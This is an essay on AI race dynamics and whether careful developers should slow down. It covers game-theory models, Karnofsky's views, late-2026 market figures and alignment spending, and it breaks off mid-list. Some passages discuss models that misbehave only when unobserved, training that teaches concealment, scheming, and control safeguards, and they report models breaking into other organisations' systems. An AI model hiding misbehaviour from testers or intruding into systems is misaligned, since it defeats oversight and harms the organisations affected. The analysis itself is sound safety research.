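# Whether safety-minded AI developers should depart from competitive norms to avoid racing

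## What it means for a developer to depart from competitive norms

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Several of them say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, while competing with one another to build it. A safety-minded developer is a frontier developer that says it takes this risk seriously and claims to act on it, whether or not it lives up to that claim.

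A safety-minded company faces an unpleasant choice once it gets close to very powerful AI, because hurrying may cause the disaster it warns about and waiting may leave the field to rivals who worry less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He fears authoritarian states, but anyone who trusts their own company more than its competitors could reason the same way. Most executives probably have that trust, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully.

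### The minefield

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compared competition among AI developers to a race through a minefield. Every runner wants to be ahead, but a careless runner may step on a mine, and a single mine could endanger them all. This shared danger separates AI from ordinary industrial risk. A carmaker that skimps on brakes hurts its own customers and pays for it in court, but a company that loses control of a very powerful AI system may do far more harm than it could ever pay for.

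Karnofsky's view rests on three assumptions. The first is that AI that can do essentially everything humans do to advance science and technology could arrive this century. The second is that such systems could end up with dangerous aims of their own, and that preventing this might take a good deal of extra work. The third is that it could be hard to tell whether a system is dangerous, because training that punishes visible misbehaviour might teach the system to hide it. The third assumption matters more than it may seem to, because if danger were easy to measure, customers, insurers and regulators could measure it too, and ordinary commerce might prevent much of the harm.

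Karnofsky then divides the actors in the race, both companies and governments, into two groups. Cautious actors take seriously the risk that an AI system will pursue aims its developers never intended, while incautious actors concentrate on deploying AI for their own gain. He hopes the cautious actors will together have enough power to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Containing them probably requires capable AI, so he wants cautious actors to stay in the race, moving fast enough that nobody can overpower them but slowly enough that they don't cause a catastrophe themselves.

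What should they do in the meantime? Karnofsky's list includes:

- alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it;
- threat assessment, which means measuring how dangerous a system is or could become and showing the result to others;
- deals, or even mergers, between developers who would both prefer to go slower;
- care over which information to share, and above all protection of the model weights, the numbers that training produces (whoever copies them has the model);
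- monitoring by governments, eventually worldwide, for dangerous projects;
- prompt use of systems that really are safe, to defend against those that aren't.

Karnofsky advises developers to put more effort into alignment, threat assessment and security than commercial incentives require, and to consider unusual or even unprecedented measures to avoid races and support monitoring. He also says they should be ready to do this while information about the risk is ambiguous and confusing. That makes his advice harder to follow, since a company has to accept a definite loss to guard against a danger it can't yet demonstrate. He adds that the outlook would be nerve-wracking even if safety took little extra effort. With enough developers in the race, somebody might still skip the extra work even if a safe system took only 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one.

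In 2023 he turned this into more practical advice in a post on his blog, Cold Takes, titled *What AI companies can do today to help*. The post repeats some of the earlier list and adds that companies should avoid hype and that, by default, the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers they put out, the better. They should also prepare for decisions that hurt the bottom line, by choosing investors and employees who will accept such decisions and by working out beforehand when they would stop training more powerful models. He acknowledged that someone might prefer powerful AI to come early, while the balance of power between countries is tolerable, or before the world has so much computing power that everything happens at once. He answered that there was at least a 10 percent chance of such AI within ten years, and that most of the protective work had barely begun. He called the case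 against acceleration his best guess and said it was not clear-cut.

In the same piece, Karnofsky also tells companies to succeed by raising money, recruiting, and staying able to build cutting-edge systems. He describes a difficult balance between success and caution, and says he writes little about success because companies will pursue it anyway.

Holden Karnofsky has a personal stake in this question. In the Cold Takes essay, he disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. He later took a job at Anthropic himself. His view that careful companies should stay at the frontier suits Anthropic, which describes itself as careful, though his advice against hype suits it less. His premises can be judged on their merits, but he is not a reliable source on which companies are cautious. He said in the essay that he could name more than one company that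 had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but he declined to name any, so readers cannot check.

### The commercial requirement

A developer departs from competitive norms when it puts more effort into safety and security than commerce requires. The commercial requirement is the effort it would make if it cared only about profit, including the effects of reputation, hiring and legal exposure on profit. Karnofsky offers a test in the Cold Takes essay. When a company presents a decision as a benefit to humanity, he often asks himself: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?"

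A chatbot that insults its users loses customers and attracts bad press, so even a company with no interest in humanity's future would pay to train the insults away. Karnofsky uses a similar example, toxic language, and points out that this kind of safety isn't necessarily good enough for the risks he worries about. A model could be polite in every conversation that anyone checks and still act differently once it has the chance to do serious damage. So a company can spend heavily on safety without doing more than its commercial interests require.

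Defending model weights against a state's intelligence service is only partly a departure from competitive norms. Any company with valuable secrets pays for ordinary security, and a thief who copies the weights has the product. But protection against a well-funded state could take years to build and go well beyond normal commercial security, and much of the harm from such a theft would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Above some level, then, security spending mostly protects people outside the company rather than its revenue. That level has presumably risen as the companies have grown, because the weights are worth more.

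A company that delays a finished model may still be acting for profit. Delay looks like the clearest departure of the three, because the company has already paid for the training and loses sales every week it waits. But a company would also delay for profit if it lacked the chips to serve the model, feared a lawsuit, or was still fixing a fault that would embarrass it at launch. The press release might be the same in each case, so to tell them apart an outsider would have to know what the company had found in the model and what it expected to lose by waiting.

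Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that safety work a company does for good publicity, or to attract and keep staff, is still commercially motivated, though he doesn't mean this as a dismissal. He argues that such work helps a business only if enough people care about AI risk, and that wider concern would make companies do more of it. Employees, customers and legislators can therefore raise the amount of safety work a company must do to compete, so a measure that was a sacrifice one year can be standard practice a few years later.

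Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a "race to the top", depends on that movement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always take much more interest in the practice afterwards. This is a chief executive's account of his own influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the mechanism but suspects it can mislead, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, whatever drew them there. His larger complaint is that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a faster race as well as a safer one, towards a standard he considers badly inadequate.

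The test shows what could justify a decision but not the motive behind it, since someone can do the profitable thing out of conscience. Nor can anybody observe a purely profit-seeking version of the same company for comparison. A company's statements to its investors are a partial substitute. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a passage quoted by a hostile newsletter, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The warning carries some weight because a false statement in a prospectus creates legal risk, but not much, because lawyers have reason to list every risk they can think of.

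### Spending more, slowing down, stopping

People who argue about whether a company should "do more for safety" often mean different things by it. The company could spend more, giving additional money, staff or computing power to alignment, threat assessment and security without changing its schedule. It could slow down, training or releasing models later than it could have while staying in the race. Or it could stop training more powerful models, either permanently or until some condition is met.

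An objection to one kind of departure may not apply to another. The worry that a less careful rival will take over is a serious objection to stopping, a weaker one to a short delay, and hardly an objection to hiring more security engineers. A company can also spend heavily on safety while it speeds up. Amodei treats safety spending and slowing down as separate. He wrote in September that risk prevention needed more than investment, because capabilities were advancing too fast for prevention to keep up. He also distinguished slowing from stopping, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". By November he was calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while promising that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

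Investing in safety and slowing down can overlap. Good researchers and chips are scarce, so a company that moves enough of them to safety work will probably slow its other work. The effect of slowing also depends on what the company slows. If it withholds a finished model from customers, it loses revenue, but its engineers can still use that model to build the next one. If it postpones pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of making a new model, it delays the capability itself, as Anthropic said it was doing when it put off a training run by at least six weeks in November 2026.

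Whether a developer counts as slow depends on the comparison, since it can fall behind its own plan and still be moving faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By that estimate, a six-week delay would put Anthropic behind its plan even though the company was still speeding up relative to the year before.

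### The market at the end of 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold most of the top places in AI model rankings and often trade them. Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on a composite index of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's best model had 50. Google then reached 60 with Gemini 4 Carbon, and Anthropic retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 18 November, Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Other rankings have different leaders. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues,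 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of specialised professional work. In late November, users who voted blind on the Arena website preferred Google's models, and a Meta model placed fourth and the best Chinese model 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He has a reason to stress how close the race is, because it makes Anthropic's own delay look more generous. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* gives a second estimate of the gap with China, about seven months. How much of its lead a company gives up by delaying depends on which rival it has in mind. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American developer, and about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China.

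So much money is at stake that delaying a model by a few weeks matters. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its annualized revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of December, according to an unnamed Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in a stock-market debut, and ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion based on its outstanding shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion in a private sale of shares to a group of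 companies that included Google, its direct competitor. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so the people who decide how long to hold a model back have a large personal financial stake in the decision. OpenAI may list as early as 2027.

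## How a race lowers safety, and when careful rivals can avoid it

When a company holds a model back for six weeks, the effect on safety depends partly on whether its rivals use the time to overtake it or slow down as well. Economists study choices like this with games, simple models in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. Two small games show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether a company should slow down alone.

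### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to be careful or race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, including profit and the chance of a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other is careful | racer 4, careful developer 0 | racer 3, careful developer 0 |
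| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer with a careful rival gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If the rival races, the developer gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is one point better either way, so the developer's best choice doesn't depend on how likely the rival is to be careful. Both developers reason like this, so they race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had been careful.

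In the assurance game, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful with probability p, being careful is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Being careful is therefore better when p is above one half. Two developers who would both prefer caution can still end up racing because each expects the other to race.

If one developer irreversibly commits to caution and its rival can see this, the rival's best response depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races, because it gets 4 by racing and only 3 by being careful, and the careful developer gets nothing. In the assurance game, the rival is careful too, because it gets 4 by being careful and only 3 by racing. A company in an assurance game can therefore end the race by itself if it can prove that it has slowed down.

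Developers in a prisoner's dilemma can have a reason to stay careful if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each stays careful until the other races, and then races forever. A developer that races first gains one point now and loses two points in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction δ of the round before, staying careful is at least as good as racing when 3/(1 − δ) is at least 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or when δ is at least one third. That threshold is fairly low, but the argument depends on there being later rounds. If one developer could pull decisively ahead, or if the first serious accident could end the game, the threat of future retaliation is a much weaker deterrent.

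### Changing the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, generalise the calculation. (All three listed OpenAI as their employer.) Let a be a developer's payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone races, and d when both race. Being careful is the better bet if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. The authors draw five factors from this formula that make cooperation likelier:

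- high trust, meaning a higher p;
- shared upside, a higher a;
- low exposure, meaning that a developer loses less when it is careful alone;
- low advantage, a lower c;
- shared downside, a lower d.

In the assurance game above, suppose being left behind did less harm, so that a lone careful developer got 0.5 instead of 0. A developer would then need only a one-third chance that its rival was careful to justify being careful itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help, because racing is the better choice at every value of p. But if courts or regulators took two points from any developer that raced, caution would become the better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues think something like this explains why drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't cut safety testing to get ahead. They expect weaker pressure on AI companies to be careful, partly because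 buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and partly because much of the harm would fall on other people.

Companies that cooperate in this sense can all meet a minimum level of precaution and still compete on everything else. The paper's whole analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though the paper acknowledges that latecomers often do better. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed on this point. The top places in the AI rankings changed hands so often that a few weeks' lead can't have decided much, but such close competition also increases the temptation to cut corners, since a small gain in speed can change the rankings.

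Askell and colleagues list several simplifications. In practice, companies can be careful to different degrees, they can neglect safety without meaning to, and they may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept its word. The last may matter most, because a developer can't reward a rival's caution unless it can recognise it.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race allows for degrees of care and for more than two developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

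- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others, between 0 and 1.

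The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, every team skips them. Raising μ lowers the risk in every version of the model.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, more than losing to another team, so the team gains εse/μ. But the chance of disaster if it wins also rises by ε. Since it wins one time in n, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en.

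If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, which isn't worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or the maximum of 1 if the gap is large enough.

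The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not always. If teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, but further knowledge doesn't always add risk, although the paper's abstract suggests it does. With two teams and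 both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know every team's.

"Enmity" here means any reason to prefer one's own victory, not only hatred. A company that expects to earn a trillion dollars by winning has it, and so does a company that believes nobody else can be trusted with the technology. If enmity were zero, no team would cut corners. So in this model, a safety-minded developer's distrust of its rivals, which is its main reason for staying in the race, also makes the race more dangerous.

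Armstrong and colleagues have all the teams choose at once, but their payoffs can also be used to calculate what happens if one team commits first. Take two teams that don't know their capabilities, with e and μ both equal to 1. If they choose at once, each picks a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If one team visibly commits to total safety, its rival doesn't need to cut safety as much to win, and its best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.82. The risk falls to about 12 percent, and the committed team's payoff rises to 0.33. If the rival doesn't notice the commitment and stays at 0.5, the risk falls only to 44 percent and the committed team's payoff drops to 0.125, half of what it gets when both choose at once.

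The result is worse with three teams. The two uncommitted teams still compete with each other, so they raise their safety only from 0.33 to about 0.48. The risk of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent, but the committed team's payoff falls from 0.11 to 0.04. A lone careful developer can therefore reduce the risk for everyone and still leave itself worse off, at least if it counts a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

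These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the race has a single finish line, that the winner's precautions alone decide whether a disaster happens, and that every precaution slows a team down, even the kind that customers would pay for. It also assumes that teams can't change their minds partway through, which matters a good deal for its implications about secrecy.

### Models in which rivals can respond

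*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuous risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Otherwise, there is no risk.

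A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of an all-out race in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety, and they can't sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable, and both firms would rather have restraint.
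- Above (1 − g)α, an all-out race is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

The middle range is essentially an assurance game. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Suppose the rival always races. A leader that slows down until the rival catches up, and then races again, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 percent, but a profit-maximising firm would still refuse to slow down. If the rival instead slows down too once it has caught up, the leader's initial slowdown leads to permanent safety.

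Faster progress on safety and greater patience both widen the range in which restraint can last. But a firm that is already far past the threshold may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and would itself be risky. This gives firms a reason to slow down early. The hazard counts only the firms' own lost profits, so a race that falls below the lower cutoff can still be a very bad risk for everyone else.

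Secrecy has nearly the opposite effect here from the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. If progress stays hidden until a model is released, a firm can race in private and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, restraint can then survive only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten that delay. The two papers differ because Armstrong's teams can't react to what they learn, so they learn only how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up. AI companies revise their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably closer to reality for most of the race. That might change near the end, if one firm could build a decisive lead before anyone could respond.

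Competition can also push firms into a race that they expect to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Beyond a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed and raises the risk, which agrees with most older results on the number of teams.

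*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and argues, more hopefully, that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so a larger W makes losing worse, as greater enmity does. The result therefore depends on how much governments think they would lose by coming second, which nobody has measured well.

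Experiments with people are scarcer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development earned more in every round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a safe rival and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which gave the same game to language models. But each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would lose everything at the end. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development is plausible but exploratory, and the preregistered comparison between risk levels gave a null result. Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one careless racer puts everyone at risk.

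### Karnofsky's objection

All this modelling may be irrelevant if some developers simply want to race. Holden Karnofsky argued this in July 2025, six months after he joined Anthropic, in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or have any other coordination problem. He says too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they'd have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people.

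He then considers a more extreme case, in which everyone in the world who shares his fears refuses to work on AI capabilities. He expects progress would slow slightly because some talent would be gone, but others would pick up the investment and many of the staff. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but he thinks the overall result would be bad. He also rejects a more philosophical argument, that people should act as they would want everyone who reasons like them to act. He says the rivals he worries about don't reason like him, so he can't infer anything about their restraint from his own.

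Game theorists call the situation he describes deadlock. Suppose a rival gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both developers race, 2 if both are careful, and 0 if it is careful alone. Racing is always its best choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it also prefers a race to a joint slowdown, so neither trust nor a good example will change its mind. A law might, and Karnofsky says in the same interview that getting the risk really low would require rules that everyone has to follow.

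His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the dilemma might have been real around 2019 to 2021, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky agreed that this was "directionally true", but he doubted that a slowdown then would have been large, or that people would have used the time well. Wiblin also wondered whether executives were privately more frightened than they let on. Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what the major players said in private, and that hidden fear wasn't a major factor. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wished to slow down, and that it would surprise him if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people working on AI in China.

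Karnofsky has access that outsiders lack, but he also has a stake in Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and if he is right, much of the moral case against working there fails. His argument also treats rivals as more alike than they may be. A company could be in an assurance game with one competitor and in deadlock with another, in which case a careful first step might slow only the former.

### Telling the games apart

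By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were describing the race in the way Karnofsky had rejected. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories said that competitive pressure kept any lab from slowing alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing was "in everyone's interest". Fudenberg and Koh note that even Musk voiced support for a slower pace in September.

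That is some evidence against deadlock, though not much. In both simple games, a developer does better when its rival is careful, whatever it plans to do itself, so a company that intends to race still has reason to praise restraint. The employees have less to gain from a bluff, but they don't set their companies' schedules. Axios calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its description fits an assurance game equally well, because in both games being careful alone is the worst outcome and joint caution is better than a joint race. The games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down.

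How companies respond to a proposed deal or a rival's slowdown would be better evidence of which game they are in. A deadlocked company would reject even an enforceable joint slowdown. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would accept an enforceable deal, but without one it would keep racing even if it saw a rival slow down. A company in an assurance game would slow down too, once it was confident that the rival's slowdown was real. This test could still mislead, because a company in an assurance game might keep racing if it doubted the rival's slowdown, and so look like one in a prisoner's dilemma.

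Inspection would help for a similar reason. A company in an assurance game benefits from letting rivals check its unreleased models and its use of computing power, because rivals who trust it have a reason to be careful themselves. A company that plans to cheat wants thorough checks on everyone else and weak ones on itself. Internal plans would reveal more, especially any for what the company would do if its main competitor stopped for three months. Companies rarely publish those plans, so outsiders will mostly have to judge from the terms a company accepts and from what it does after a rival slows down.

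## Alignment work beyond what customers require

Extra alignment work is the easiest departure from competitive norms to defend, because a company can hire more alignment researchers without knowing which game it is in, and they can work while the race goes on. If the company publishes their results, those results help whoever wins. But a company can easily exaggerate how much extra work it does by counting work it would have done for its customers anyway.

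### What customers pay for

Customers pay for models that follow instructions and refuse plainly harmful requests, and businesses also want models that won't obey malicious instructions hidden in documents they read. A company that cared only about profit would have much less reason to find out whether a model behaves well in tests because it has good aims or because it has learned what testers look for.

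Developers can only penalise bad behaviour they see. A model therefore gets the same reward whether it gives up the behaviour or confines it to situations where nobody will notice, so training can produce either result.

Suppose a company trains 100 models. Sixty behave well everywhere, 30 misbehave openly, and 10 misbehave only when they can tell they aren't being tested. If the company throws away the 30 that fail its tests, the share of bad models falls from 40 percent to 14 percent, but repeating the tests won't find the ones that remain. If it instead retrains the 30 until they pass, and half improve while the other half learn to hide their misbehavior, it ends up with 25 bad models out of 100, and its tests can't detect any of them. These numbers are invented, but a company will usually choose retraining because a frontier model costs so much to train.

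Customers couldn't tell these models apart either, but their demand for assurance may be growing. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A business that lets an AI agent use its network now has a reason to ask how its supplier would notice such behaviour.

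Extra alignment work can't produce certainty. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, argues that nobody will ever know that alignment is solved, because people will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and the checkers might be scheming too. He compares this to language, where nobody can prove that another person understands them, yet people communicate well enough. This is a good argument against demanding proof, but not against gathering more evidence. The comparison is also a little too comforting, since someone who misunderstands a word, unlike a scheming AI, usually has no reason to hide it.

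### Looking past good behaviour

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Other researchers audit models for hidden aims. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a technique that trains a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular uses. The technique also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. An auditor could use a similar technique to look for behaviour that ordinary tests had missed, though the model's reports would still need checking.

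A company can also prepare for the possibility that the audit fails. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, a list of recommendations for companies building very powerful AI, calls for "control", meaning monitoring and other safeguards that should hold even if a model is scheming (acting safe while undermining safety measures to gain power). A company would test these safeguards by assuming that the model is scheming and working out what it could get away with. The company would also observe how the model behaves in simulated high-stakes situations, including fake escapes that appear to succeed.

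Research on future systems has even less to offer today's customers. Scalable oversight, for example, is the study of how to align systems smarter than people. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the forerunner of a larger study from August, AI agents worked on one version of this problem, training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it.

Commercial incentives can even favour the less aligned system. In another study on its blog, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so a customer who looked only at effectiveness would choose the team.

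Companies can also help outside safety researchers. AI Lab Watch recommends giving them deeper access to released models, including the ability to fine-tune them, study their internal activity and use versions with the safety filters off. This takes engineers' time, and the researchers may find problems that embarrass the company, but finding such problems is part of the reason to give them access.

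### OpenAI's 20 percent

Extra alignment work can be measured in staff, computing power or the delay a company accepts, but each measure can mislead. For example, a company can rename a product team as a safety team, and a share of computing power means little unless everyone knows the total being divided.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". According to half a dozen anonymous sources cited in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never got close to that. Managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the roughly 25 people left.

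One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. The promise was also worded as a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If a company's total doubles every year, a constant 20 percent of the original amount is 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year, and a constant 5 percent is about 0.6 percent.

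According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Even that could have been on schedule in the first year under the loosest reading of the pledge. Nobody could have proved OpenAI in breach before 2027, three years after the team was disbanded.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Five said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board tried to fire Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team and had voted for the firing, stopped taking part in its work after that. Another source, however, said the team had been short of chips from the start. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, confirmed the central complaint under his own name, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

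Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn reads their plan as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making later, more powerful models safe. There is a reasonable case for this shift, since researchers learn a lot from real systems, but it also moved the work closer to what a company would do for its customers anyway.

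### Anthropic's staff transfers

In 2026, while its next training run was delayed, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models.

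These people could otherwise have made Anthropic's models more capable or cheaper to run, so the transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice than a new budget line would be. But the total covers four kinds of work, and some of that work, such as better safeguards against misuse, also helps to sell the product. The effect also depends on how long people stay, since a hundred people put in about 11.5 person-years over six weeks and 100 over a year.

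Such figures are more informative than Amodei's statement in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That phrase could mean a tenth of its work or half.

More staff may not be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", which suggests he expects careful engineering to solve much of the problem. The blogger thezvi calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, moving experienced engineers from other teams to alignment could help a great deal. But if alignment needs a new scientific idea, they may mostly improve methods that won't work on much more powerful systems.

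### Automating the work

AI might do some of the missing researchers' work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten problems. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, and Anthropic has a clear interest in showing that safety research can keep up with its products.

The problems included deception, power seeking, hallucination, prompt injection and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. They worked in a loop:

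1. An agent read a shared survey of past research and the results so far, then chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared what they had learned.

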